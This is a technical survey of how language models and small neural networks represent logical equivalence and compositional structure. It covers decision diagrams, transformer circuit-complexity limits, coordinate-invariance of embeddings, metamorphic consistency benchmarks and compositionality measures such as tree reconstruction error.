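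With p ordered before q, the ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) for p→q tests p first and ends at 1 if p is false. If p is true, it tests q and ends at q's value. The diagram for ¬p∨q is identical. After duplicate nodes and redundant tests are removed, each Boolean function has exactly one smallest diagram for a given order of atoms. Two such diagrams can be compared in constant time if they use the same order, according to *The Language of Search* (2011), and they can be conjoined efficiently. OBDDs therefore have both the invariance and the operations that a logical test checks for.

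Ordered binary decision diagrams can become very large. *Augmenting Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams with Conjunctive Decomposition* (2014) describes an "explosion in size" for many types of knowledge base. For the formula "a₁ and b₁, or a₂ and b₂, or …" with 20 pairs, a diagram that tests each a and then its partner b needs 40 decision nodes. If it tests all the a's before any of the b's, it needs over a million, because it has to keep track of which of the 2²⁰ combinations of a's occurred, and each combination makes different b's relevant.

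A better order solves the problem here, but most Boolean functions need exponentially large OBDDs in any order. Sentential decision diagrams can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs, but Capelli and colleagues note that the canonical form of a sentential diagram can be exponentially larger than the smallest equivalent one, and that conjoining two canonical diagrams can further increase the size dramatically. They propose tree decision diagrams, which restore a minimal canonical form and efficient conjunction, and can compactly represent some formulas that OBDDs cannot.

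One can also define an embedding that merges all equivalent items and no others. Heldring and Torres (2026) do this for arguments in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*. They treat an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion, and they score two arguments by how much their premises overlap, counting equivalent premises as the same, and how much the consequences of their conclusions overlap. For example, p∧q has four consequences in their scheme (p, q, p∨q and p∧q) and p has one, so the conclusions p∧q and p score 1/4. They prove that two arguments have identical vectors exactly when their premises are equivalent and their conclusions are equivalent.

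Computing those vectors exactly would require deciding propositional equivalence, so it can't be efficient in general. Heldring and Torres instead estimate them, using a language model to extract the premises and consequences and a trained classifier to judge entailment. The proof covers the exact vectors, but the estimates are only as reliable as those two models.

### Formula evaluation in a fixed number of layers

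Evaluating a formula in one row of its truth table is much easier than checking whether two formulas agree in every row. A program can evaluate a formula such as "(1 and 0) or not 0" from the inside out, in time proportional to the formula's length. A transformer that has to answer in a single pass may not be able to do even this for every formula, because it has a fixed number of layers and formulas can nest to any depth.

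*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length can, in a single pass, solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, whose gates can take any number of inputs and test for a majority. Evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for another class, NC¹, whose circuits use gates with a limited number of inputs but can grow deeper with the logarithm of the input's length. NC¹ is widely believed, but not proven, to contain problems outside TC⁰. If it does, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate every Boolean formula in one pass. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which are commonly used to encode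 word order by rotating vectors. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the same limit applies to evaluating arithmetic expressions, because Boolean formulas can be translated into them, with "not φ" becoming 1 − φ.

The obstacle is depth of nesting. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) finds that about log(n) layers are enough for compositional questions shaped like a balanced tree with n nodes and that, under the same conjecture, a constant number is not. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* also includes a construction that evaluates circuits using two layers per level. With it, a 32-layer model could evaluate 16 levels, and "not both p and q" has only two. However, a model with enough layers may not have learned to use them this way.

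Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, removes the limit on depth. The model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back, so each pass can build on earlier results. Transformers can solve NC¹-complete problems with a number of steps proportional to the input's length, according to work reviewed in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025).

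In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the difference by training small transformers, most with four layers, to multiply sequences of 8 to 128 elements of a finite group. In the hardest case, the group has 60 elements and the problem is NC¹-complete. Models that wrote out the running product solved every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps before the answer. Models trained without intermediate steps did well on short sequences and failed on longer ones, though deeper models stayed accurate on longer sequences than shallower ones did. On two mathematics benchmarks, erasing the reasoning of larger open models lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. The exact limit of a single pass is unknown for those benchmarks, so these results are weaker evidence for the theory.

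If a probe finds no truth value in the vector at the end of a question, the model may still compute it later, in the representations of its reasoning tokens, so a tester should also look there. He and colleagues prove that once the reasoning is complete, a single pass is enough to read the answer from it. But reasoning doesn't make it easy to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. Each step takes polynomial time, so a polynomial number of steps does too, and no polynomial-time algorithm decides equivalence unless P = NP. Checking every row of the truth table would take 2ⁿ evaluations for n variables.

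### How many classes one vector can separate

Even with unlimited computing time, a vector can take only a limited number of values. A truth table for n atoms has 2ⁿ rows, and each row of a column can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible columns and the same number of classes of equivalent formulas. That is 16 classes for two atoms, 256 for three and over four billion for five.

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. Since 65,536 = 2¹⁶, it can separate all the classes for at most 16 atoms, and only if every pattern of bits is usable. Seventeen atoms would require 131,072 bits. Each doubling of the vector's size adds only one atom, so using the vectors at 1,024 positions instead of one would raise the limit from 16 atoms to 26.

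This limit doesn't affect short formulas, because there are relatively few of them. Suppose a formula has 30 atoms and up to 50 symbols. The atoms, connectives and brackets make fewer than 64 different symbols, so six bits are enough for each symbol and 300 bits are enough for the whole formula. Such formulas fall into at most about 2³⁰⁰ classes, far fewer than the vector can distinguish. Most of the classes that don't fit contain only extremely long formulas.

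Everyday sentences also tend to have few atoms and little nesting. A truth table for four atoms has only 16 rows, which a program can check instantly. So the counting limit and the complexity results don't explain why a model would fail to recognise that "not both p and q" is equivalent to "not p, or not q".

### Whether equivalent sentences should share a code

An ideal logical encoder would give all logical truths the same code, since they are all equivalent. Many philosophers think this merges sentences that should be kept distinct. Max Cresswell introduced the word "hyperintensional" in 1975 for positions in a sentence where replacing an expression with a logical equivalent can change whether the sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives an example with "see". Someone who is looking at Mary but not at John may see that Mary is eating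 an ice cream. It doesn't follow that they see that Mary is eating an ice cream and John either is or isn't eating chips, even though the two "that" clauses are logically equivalent, as p is to p∧(q∨¬q).

Belief raises the same problem, and not only for tautologies. If believing something only meant ruling out the cases in which it is false, everyone would believe everything that follows from their other beliefs. Carnap proposed comparing the parts of sentences too. In nLab's summary, two sentences are "intensionally isomorphic" roughly when their corresponding parts are logically equivalent. Logical equivalence was the loosest of the three standards of synonymy that Alonzo Church compared, and Salmon says in *Synonymy* that it "seems hopeless" for the objects of belief.

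Other philosophers resist these distinctions. Robert Stalnaker argued that someone who doubts a necessary truth has failed to grasp what the sentence expresses. This is hard to believe of a mathematician who wonders whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Timothy Williamson argues that the intuitions behind hyperintensionality are unreliable. In his example, "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" sounds better than the reverse, but "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, so the difference can't come from what the sentences mean.

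Cresswell later raised an objection that applies to encoders. Suppose C and D are equivalent but have different vectors, and the result of negation depends only on truth conditions. Then ¬C and ¬D share a vector, and so do ¬¬C and ¬¬D. If double negation always restored the original vector, C and D would also share a vector, which contradicts the assumption. A tester who wants equivalent sentences to have different vectors and two negations to cancel out must therefore let negation preserve the differences between sentences other than truth conditions.

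One approach in the encyclopedia's survey does this by representing the content of a sentence as a pair: its truth conditions and its topic. Negation changes the truth conditions and leaves the topic alone, while "and" combines the topics of its parts. In a simple version, the topic is the set of atoms mentioned. If v and w are truth-table columns and T and U are sets of atoms, then

NOT (v, T) = (1 − v, T)

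(v, T) AND (w, U) = (v × w, T ∪ U)

These operations are as exact as those on truth-table columns, but they merge fewer formulas:

| Pair of formulas | Same truth conditions | Same truth conditions and topic | Same syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and ¬¬p | Yes | Yes | No |
| p∧q and q∧p | Yes | Yes | No |
| p and p∧(q∨¬q) | Yes | No | No |
| p∨¬p and q∨¬q | Yes | No | No |

There may be no single right standard for when two sentences mean the same thing. Lois Lane, who does not know that Clark Kent is Superman, can know that Clark Kent is in New York without knowing that Superman is. But if Clark Kent is there because he loves the Guggenheim Museum, then Superman is also there because he loves the Guggenheim Museum. Here "because" permits a substitution that "knows" does not, and the encyclopedia gives a second case where the reverse is true, so neither is stricter than the other in every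 case. The standard also depends on the choice of logic. Some logicians reject the step from ¬¬p to p, and researchers have tested language models under more than one logic. Test designers therefore have to specify which kind of sameness they are testing for. The same vectors, if they separate p from p∧(q∨¬q), fail a test of truth conditions but pass a test that includes topic.

### Which changes of coordinates count as no change

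A similar choice arises for the vectors themselves. Cosine similarity, the usual evidence in studies of sentence embeddings, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we stretch the first axis by 3, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the cosine is

(3×3 + 1×(−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

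The stretch makes two apparently unrelated vectors very similar, but it loses no information because we can undo it. If the stretch only changes how we describe the representation, neither a similarity of 0 nor one of 0.8 is a fact about the representation itself.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about representations is incomplete until researchers specify which coordinate changes they treat as leaving the representation the same. These changes form a group, meaning they can be combined and undone. Researchers must also specify the object (such as a direction or a subspace), the procedure that extracts it, and the property it is supposed to have. When the coordinates change in one of these ways, the procedure's result must change with them, and the property must stay the same.

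Three groups of coordinate changes preserve different geometric properties. Isometries, such as rotations and shifts, preserve distances and lengths. Similarities also allow uniform scaling, which preserves angles and cosines but not lengths. Affine changes allow any invertible linear map plus a shift. They preserve the dimension of a subspace and whether one subspace contains another, but not angles.

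Some results about logical structure are therefore more robust than others. The fibre condition holds under any invertible change of coordinates, because it depends only on which inputs share a vector. If a linear operation plus a constant represents negation, an operation of the same form still represents it after any affine change of coordinates. The claim that negation reverses a vector's sign fails if the origin shifts, and the claim that negation is a rotation fails under uneven stretching.

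The tester can't always choose the group freely, because a model's architecture may allow changes that don't affect its output. Yao and colleagues' main example is attention. A transformer computes a query vector at one position and a key vector at another, and their dot product determines how much attention the first position pays to the second. If we multiply every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the inverse of Λ's transpose, all these dot products stay the same.

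For example, the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) have dot products of 3 and 1 with the key (2, 1). Stretching the first axis of the queries by a factor of 3 and shrinking the first axis of the keys by the same factor changes the queries to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the key to (2/3, 1), but the dot products are still 3 and 1. Building these changes into the model's weights leaves its output unchanged for every input, while the cosine between the queries goes from 0 to 0.8. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can therefore give different cosines.

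Rotary position embeddings reduce this freedom but do not remove it. They group the coordinates into pairs, and the permitted changes can rotate and scale each pair but must scale both of its coordinates by the same factor. The example would then work only if its two axes belonged to different pairs. The change also does not affect the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results, so it is no reason to distrust cosines measured there.

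KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, which can depend on the choice of coordinates, so two models that compute the same function could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues instead propose measuring how much replacing one key with another would change the attention scores on average. This measure stays the same under the permitted changes of coordinates.

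Suppose a probe's weights are (1, 1) and the average difference between true and false sentences is also (1, 1). After the stretch, the difference is (3, 1), but the weights must become (1/3, 1) to give the same readings. The two directions were identical and now have a cosine of 0.6. Researchers who compare a probe's direction with the direction they add to change a model's behaviour therefore rely on a particular choice of coordinates, whether or not they state it.

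Rotating a hidden layer's vectors and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that take them as input leaves the output of a simple feedforward network unchanged. In transformers, the output generally stays only approximately the same because of how they normalise their vectors. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) rotated a layer of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and compared the vectors before and after. A loss based on matching individual numbers rose to about 700,000, while one based on CKA, which compares patterns of similarity between inputs, stayed at zero.

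Han also found that models can agree on CKA and still behave differently. He damaged a model and then restored its representations to a CKA of about 0.99 with the original, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse.

One can reasonably object that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who wants to generalise from that geometry must show that it is stable across training runs. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often published results would change.

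The largest group of transformations is not always the best choice. If a test uses 500 sentences and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the 500 vectors from each model are linearly independent, some invertible linear map will turn one model's vectors into the other's exactly. A comparison that disregards differences due to invertible linear maps therefore cannot distinguish any two such models, even if one is trained and the other has random weights.

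## Behavioural tests with logically equivalent inputs

Stretching a layer's coordinates can change every cosine similarity without changing the model's answers. A test that uses only the answers therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. It also works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

The usual method, metamorphic testing, comes from software engineering, where testers often don't know the correct output for an input. They change the input in a way that should change the output in a known way, or not at all, and compare the two outputs. For example, a route planner should find the same shortest distance from A to B as from B to A on a map with no one-way streets. If the distances differ, the program has a bug, even if nobody knows the true distance. To test logical reasoning, researchers rewrite a problem using a rule that provably preserves the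 answer, then count how often a model's answer changes.

### One problem in four forms

Suppose the premises are "If the door is locked and the alarm is on, the light is green", "The light is not green" and "The door is locked". Together they entail "The alarm is off". With p for the locked door, q for the alarm being on and r for the green light, the first premise is (p∧q)→r. Each rule in this table turns the formula in the row above into an equivalent one:

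| Rule | First premise | English version |
|---|---|---|
| None | (p∧q)→r | If the door is locked and the alarm is on, the light is green |
| Double negation | ¬¬(p∧q)→r | If it is not false that the door is locked and the alarm is on, the light is green |
| De Morgan | ¬(¬p∨¬q)→r | If it is false that the door is unlocked or the alarm is off, the light is green |
| Contraposition | ¬r→(¬p∨¬q) | If the light is not green, the door is unlocked or the alarm is off |

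The last step also removes a double negation. Each of the four formulas is false only when the door is locked, the alarm is on and the light is not green, so replacing one with another can't change what follows from the premises. A model that accepts the conclusion in one version and rejects it in another has made at least one mistake, although the comparison doesn't show which answer is wrong.

Consistent answers are weaker evidence. A model that answered "unknown" to every question would never change its answer.

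### How often answers change

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure for first-order logic. It uses three benchmarks that provide each problem both in English and as formulas. It applies one of 20 rules to the formulas, and a language model translates the result back into English. The model under test then answers "true", "false" or "unknown" to both versions.

They gave 3,091 such pairs to six models, all older than the strongest current ones, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed its answer least often, on 20.8% of pairs, and DeepSeek Reasoner most often, on 29.4%. The rate depended heavily on the rule. These are averages over the six models:

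| Change to the problem | Changed answers |
|---|---|
| Reorder the premises | 14.8% |
| Repeat a premise | 15.9% |
| Replace "if p then q" with "not p, or q" | 26.5% |
| Move negations inward (De Morgan and similar rules) | 32.3% |
| Negate the conclusion twice | 33.4% |
| Replace predicates with meaningless labels | 34.0% |
| Add "or" and a false statement to the conclusion | 37.5% |

Repeating a premise adds no information and requires no logical insight, yet it changed about one answer in six. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often a model changes its answer when it receives the identical problem twice, so some of these changes may be random. As a rough guide, only the part of a change rate above about 15% suggests a specific difficulty with logical form.

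*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did measure how often answers change at random, by giving models the original problems twice. The researchers generated multi-step deductions and rewrote each step using double negation, a De Morgan law or the "not p, or q" form, chosen at random. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers on the rewritten problems, about 20 percentage points more than when the original problems were repeated. Explaining the equivalence rules in the prompt hardly helped. Accuracy on the rewritten problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen.

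The rate of changed answers is a poor measure of quality by itself. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, asking DeepSeek Reasoner to think step by step raised the rate from 20.7% to 29.4%, but accuracy on the original problems also rose, from 61.8% to 72.4%. Without this instruction, the model had often given the same wrong answer twice, which counts as consistent. The share of pairs with two correct answers is more informative than the rate of changed answers, and it rose from 49.9% to 56.7%.

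### What the rewrite rules cover

Zhou and colleagues prove that six of their rules are "complete", meaning they can put any first-order formula into prenex negation normal form. In this form, "every" and "some" come first, negation applies only to the smallest units, and the only connectives are "and" and "or". The premise about the door, for example, becomes ¬p∨¬q∨r.

The six rules fall far short of covering every equivalence, which no computable normal form could do because first-order equivalence is undecidable. They can't even convert between the equivalent formulas p and p∧p, because both are already in normal form.

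Also, the claim that each formula has only one normal form holds only if the procedure fixes which quantifier to move first. For example, "Everything is P and something is R" can become either "for every x there is a y such that x is P and y is R" or "there is a y such that for every x, x is P and y is R", and both satisfy all the conditions.

### Faulty translations and unequal difficulty

A changed answer counts against a model only if the two English problems have the same correct answer. Zhou and colleagues checked 360 of the changed answers they had counted as failures. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 as suspicious, and human reviewers found four mistranslations and one misread output among those, or about 1.4% of the 360. But the audit compared only the rewritten English with the rewritten formulas, so it could not detect a mismatch between the original English and the original formulas.

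One of Zhou and colleagues' examples contains such a mismatch. In the English problem, a text-summarisation model uses machine learning algorithms, the other premises rule out unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and the question is whether it uses supervised learning. The formula for the premise about this model means only that anything it uses is a machine learning algorithm, which would be true even if it used nothing. The conclusion requires that it use at least one supervised learning algorithm. When meaningless labels replaced the predicates, the tested model answered "unknown" because nothing guaranteed that such an algorithm existed. Zhou and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure, but "unknown" is the correct answer to the rewritten problem. It's unclear how common such cases are, so 1.4% is best treated as a minimum.

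The words "or" and "if" can also mean something different in ordinary English than in logic. Another of their rewrites turns "All citizens of Lawton Park use the zip code 98199" into an "either … or" sentence, on which each person either isn't a citizen or uses that zip code. In logic, both parts of an "or" can be true, but a reader who takes "either … or" to rule that out would infer that everyone who uses the zip code is a citizen. In the premises, a man called Daniel uses it, so the answer to "Is Daniel a citizen?" would change from "unknown" to "true", though the actual question is about someone else. Contraposition can also fail in ordinary English. "If it rains, it won't rain heavily" is sensible, but its contrapositive, "If it rains heavily, it won't rain", is absurd.

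Equivalent problems can also differ in difficulty. In the door example, the original premise requires reasoning backwards from the light to the failure of the condition, whereas the contraposed premise gives "the door is unlocked or the alarm is off" in one forward step. Liu and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from form by comparing two rewritten versions, one with mixed rewrites and one that used only "not p, or q". Qwen's answers still differed on 19.2% of problems. o3 answered 12.5% of problems correctly in one version only and 10.8% in the other only, so neither version was much harder overall.

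This is good evidence that neither form is harder in general, but particular problems could still be harder in one form or the other, with the differences cancelling out. Liu and colleagues measured random variation only on the original problems. Models were less accurate on the rewritten problems, and their answers to those may also vary more from run to run.

### Memorised theorems in unfamiliar forms

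A model may have seen a public benchmark problem during training and remember its answer, in which case only the rewritten version requires reasoning. Replacing meaningful words with labels makes memory less useful, but it also stops the model from using background knowledge that may have legitimately helped it.

Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested memorised knowledge in *TREAT*. They collected 737 named theorems, rewrote their formulas, and asked models to name the theorems. For example, a ≤ b might become "there is some s ≥ 0 with b = a + s", or "the minimum of (b − a − s)² over all s ≥ 0 is zero". They evaluated six models on six rewrites of each of 160 theorems that all six had reported as known.

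GPT-5.4 Pro named the correct theorem in 60.7% of cases, Gemma 3 12B in 52.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52.5%. The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 Pro named the wrong theorem in 17.8% of cases, while GPT-OSS 120B named the correct one in only 11.2% because it usually declined to name any.

These scores don't show how much the rewriting lowered performance, because Mazdarani and Toxtli relied on the models' own reports that they knew the theorems and did not measure how often each model could name a theorem from its standard formula. A second experiment suggests that some of the missed theorems had been learned but were hard to retrieve. Giving Qwen3 Coder 480B a hint about the area of mathematics after it failed raised its total from 46.9% to 77.5%, and it named no theorem for any of 960 invalid statements. However, a quarter of its first answers had been malformed, so part of the gain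 may come from better formatting. The same kind of hint led Gemma 3 27B to name a theorem for 329 of the 960 invalid statements.

Naming theorems also requires distinguishing some statements that are logically equivalent. Under the usual assumptions about vectors and their lengths, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the triangle inequality both always hold, so they are logically equivalent. A model that represented all equivalent statements identically couldn't distinguish the two.

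### Changing the logic instead of the wording

A model can score well on a consistency test by ignoring part of the prompt. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) instead kept the problem fixed and changed a rule of the logic so that the correct answer also changed.

They used modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", in which a statement can be true in some possible worlds and false in others. A statement is necessary at a world if it is true at every world accessible from there. "If q is necessary, then it is necessary that q is necessary" is valid when accessibility is transitive, meaning that if world 1 is accessible from world 0, and world 2 from world 1, then world 2 is also accessible from world 0.

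Without transitivity, three worlds are enough for a counterexample. Let each world access itself, let 0 and 1 access each other, and let 1 and 2 access each other. Let q be true at 0 and 1 but false at 2. World 0 accesses only 0 and 1, so q is necessary at world 0. World 1 also accesses 2, so q isn't necessary at world 1. Since world 0 accesses world 1, it is not necessary at world 0 that q is necessary.

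The main test has 160 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair have the same premises and conclusion but state different rules, such as symmetric instead of transitive accessibility. Automated theorem provers supplied the correct answers, and Andrieu and Sileo accepted "valid" only with a proof and "invalid" only with a counterexample. A model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right. Random guessing scores 25%, giving the same answer to both prompts scores zero, and a strategy that uses the rule but ignores the formula scores at most 50%.

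| Model | Pairs with both answers correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning | 88.1% |

The first five rows are for direct yes-or-no answers. Unreadable replies counted as wrong, which lowered Claude's score. It got 89.7% of the pairs right when both replies were readable. The DeepSeek models scored well below chance, as they would if they usually gave the same answer under both rules. They would look very stable in a test that only counted changed answers. With reasoning switched on, V4 Flash followed the stated rule in most cases with the same prompts.

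Wording also affected scores in a smaller comparison of 50 pairs. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38% when the prompts named properties such as transitivity, 6% when they defined the properties instead, and 44% when they used formal notation.

### From answers to representations

Vegner and colleagues argue that systematic behaviour is evidence of systematic representations only if the task can't be solved without them. In their example from animal psychology, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Some animals succeeded by responding to how varied the items were, without any concept of "same". Likewise, a transformer predicted the next turn in Manhattan taxi routes very well, but the map it had learned contained impossible roads. Its routes often failed when researchers forced it to make detours.

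If a model succeeds at a task that requires systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that its representations are systematic. Vegner and colleagues think confirming this still requires looking inside the model. They consider failure ambiguous too, because a model may have the right representations and fail to use them, much as a distracted child may fail a test on something they understand.

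A model can answer equivalent inputs consistently without representing them the same way. For example, a network could store each formula's syntax tree in its middle layers and evaluate its truth table only in the last few. It would answer every equivalent version identically, yet equivalent formulas would have different vectors through most of the network. Consistency guarantees only that the final answer is the same, and in these tests an answer has two or three possible values. A reasoning model could similarly rewrite the premises in a standard form before it answers. V4 Flash's 88.1% is therefore evidence about the whole procedure, including the reasoning tokens, and not about the vectors it computes when it first reads the prompt.

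A language model can answer logically equivalent problems inconsistently even when it has access to their shared structure, as an experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. They gave a model an extra vector for each problem. A program turns the formal version of the problem into an ordered binary decision diagram, a separate network encodes the diagram as a vector, and some of the language model's layers can attend to that vector. Equivalent problems have the same diagram, so they get the same vector.

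For Llama-3.1-8B trained by reinforcement learning on "if … then" problems, the extra vector cut the share of answers that changed on the mixed rewrites from 37.1% to 16.6% and raised accuracy on those rewrites from 62.7% to 66.8%. But across three training methods and four sets of rewrites, models with the vector still changed 13% to 22% of their answers. Some of these changes may be random, since Liu and colleagues don't report how often these models change their answers when the same input is run again. The rest must come from the wording, which the model still reads alongside the vector.

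The extra vectors also seem fairly well organised. Liu and colleagues took the vector for a problem's rules up to a given step and subtracted the sum of two vectors, one for the earlier rules and one for the new rule. The difference pointed in nearly the same direction across problems, with an average alignment of 0.91, compared with 0.36 for the language model's own text vectors. This is roughly what one would expect if combining rules meant adding their vectors and the same constant vector each time, although the alignment score ignores the size of the difference.

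An ordinary program could quickly determine from the diagram whether the premises entail the conclusion, but the model with access to an encoding of the diagram was right only about two thirds of the time. We can't tell from the model's answers alone whether the encoding loses some of the diagram's information or the model hasn't learned to use the encoding.

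## Experiments on small models with a known grammar

Nobody has a complete grammar of English, so researchers who test a large language model have to assume which parts a sentence has and how their meanings combine. If the test fails, the fault may lie in those assumptions rather than in the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a small language and training small models on it, because they then know the parts of every expression, the rules for combining them and the meaning of the result. They also control which combinations a model sees in training. Small models need little compute, so researchers can train many of them from different random starting weights and check whether a result depends on those weights.

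### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, introduced a measure for this setting called tree reconstruction error. It requires a derivation for each input, which is a tree showing the input's smallest parts (its primitives) and the order in which they combine. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a distance between representations and an operator that combines two representations into one.
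2. Assign each primitive a vector with unknown values.
3. Predict each input's representation by combining the vectors of its primitives as the tree prescribes.
4. Adjust the vectors to make the total distance between the predictions and the network's actual representations as small as possible.
5. Report the average distance that remains.

The vectors for the primitives don't have to come from the network, which is useful because a network may represent red squares and red circles without ever receiving "red" alone as input.

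Suppose a network represents each of four objects by a single number:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 5 |
| Blue | 6 | 8 |

With addition as the operator, these codes fit exactly, for example with red 1, blue 4, square 2 and circle 4. Adding 1 to both colours and subtracting 1 from both shapes gives an equally good fit, so the fitted values for the parts have no meaning on their own.

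If the code for the blue circle changes from 8 to 12, going from red to blue adds 3 for squares but 7 for circles. An additive rule must add the same amount for both. The least-squares solution adds 5, for example with red 0, blue 5, square 2 and circle 6. It predicts 2 for the red square, 6 for the red circle, 7 for the blue square and 11 for the blue circle, and each prediction is off by 1.

The error is the same size in every cell even though we changed only one code. In a grid of five colours and five shapes, the same change would leave an error of 2.56 in the altered cell and at most 0.64 in any other, so a tester needs a fairly large grid to identify the exception.

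The choice of operator also matters, even after the tester has ruled out arbitrary functions. If the 8 were a 10, addition would fail but multiplication would fit exactly, with red as 1, blue as 2, square as 3 and circle as 5.

A network that gave all four objects the code 7 would also have an error of zero, since each colour could be assigned 3 and each shape 4. Andreas found that this happens in practice. He trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker sees two objects, each with two attributes, and sends a short string to a listener, who has to reconstruct them. Plain addition would be unsuitable here because it gives the same result for a green square and a blue triangle as for a green triangle and a blue square. Andreas instead multiplied the two inputs by different fitted matrices before adding them, so an input's contribution could depend on its place in the tree.

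Pairs with a lower tree reconstruction error had a smaller gap between their rewards on familiar and new objects (r = 0.50). But they also tended to earn less overall (r = 0.57), largely because many low-error languages were trivial, with speakers sending the same message whatever they saw. A low error was not necessary for success either. Two languages with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned rewards of 0.61 and 0.59 on new objects. This measure therefore also needs a separate check that different inputs get different representations. (Andreas also applied the measure to two-word English phrases.)

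### Testing the measures on hand-made codes

We can test a measure of compositionality by applying it to codes whose structure we already know. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) did this in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*. They applied seven measures to nine codes for objects that each have one of 25 colours and one of 25 shapes. They wrote the codes by hand, so no network's training could affect the result.

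They call a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a message is the overlap of the meanings of its parts, as "blue circle" picks out whatever is both blue and a circle. Much of natural language doesn't work this way. A good cook is not just someone who is both good and a cook, and "not" doesn't refer to any set of objects that could overlap with another. One of their codes was trivially compositional, six were compositional in some other way, and two were not compositional at all. These are examples of three of the codes:

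| Code | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivially compositional | hf | hi | jf |
| Order-sensitive | dd | da | cd |
| Holistic (arbitrary strings) | ia | hj | gc |

In the order-sensitive code, "d" means blue in first position and square in second. Another code has a word, "x", for "box" but none for "circle", so "!x" ("not box") means circle.

Nearly all the measures gave the trivial code a high score and the two non-compositional codes low scores. But most also gave low scores to the six codes with more complex rules, or detected only the simplest of those rules, such as negation and word order. Only tree reconstruction error, with a linear operator, gave all six high scores. One behavioural measure, which also failed, trained a listener network on 80% of the messages and tested it on the rest. The listener did badly on several codes that follow exact rules.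 A model may therefore fail on new combinations because a code's rule is hard to learn, not because the code lacks one.

Korbak and colleagues also compared operators. A small neural network with 50 hidden units gave low errors even for the random and holistic codes, so its errors did not distinguish compositional codes from arbitrary ones. Addition gave much the same results as the linear operator. This was to be expected because a colour always fills the same place in the tree in these codes, and multiplying a freely fitted colour vector by a matrix gives a vector that could have been fitted directly. The result doesn't show that addition is enough for a language in which "John" can be the one who loves or the one who is loved.

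### Homomorphism error

Zhiyu An and Wan Du applied a similar idea to small transformers in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*. Their language is based on SCAN, a 2018 benchmark in which models convert commands into sequences of actions. A command can be an action (such as "walk" or "jump"), a command with a modifier ("twice" or "thrice"), or two commands joined by "then". "Jump twice" becomes "jump jump", and "look then walk" becomes "look walk". In some experiments, An and Du also inserted meaningless words such as "foo" at random places in the training commands.

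They measured two errors at each layer. Write r(e) for the representation of a command e. The modifier error is the average of

‖N(r(e)) − r(e twice)‖²

where N is an operator fitted to predict the effect of "twice", and "thrice" has its own operator. The sequence error is the corresponding average for "then", with an operator that takes two representations. An and Du fitted three families of operators (linear maps, bilinear maps and small neural networks) and reported the average error across the three. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and tested the models on commands with 5 to 12 actions, longer than any in training.

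| Change in training | Modifier error | Accuracy on longer commands |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 layers | Almost no change | About 40–60% throughout |
| Commands with one action only | 0.015–0.018 | 35–47% |
| Commands with two or more actions | 0.005–0.007 | 40–60% |
| No meaningless words | About 0.002 | About 47% |
| 15 meaningless words | About 0.012 | About 42% |

The sequence error stayed roughly constant as the number of meaningless words increased. An and Du plotted mean accuracy against mean modifier error across the noise levels, and a quadratic or cubic curve accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. They then trained new models with the modifier error at layers 2 and 4 added to the training loss. This reduced the modifier error (p = 0.00011) and the sequence error (p = 0.001), and raised accuracy on longer commands (p = 0.023).

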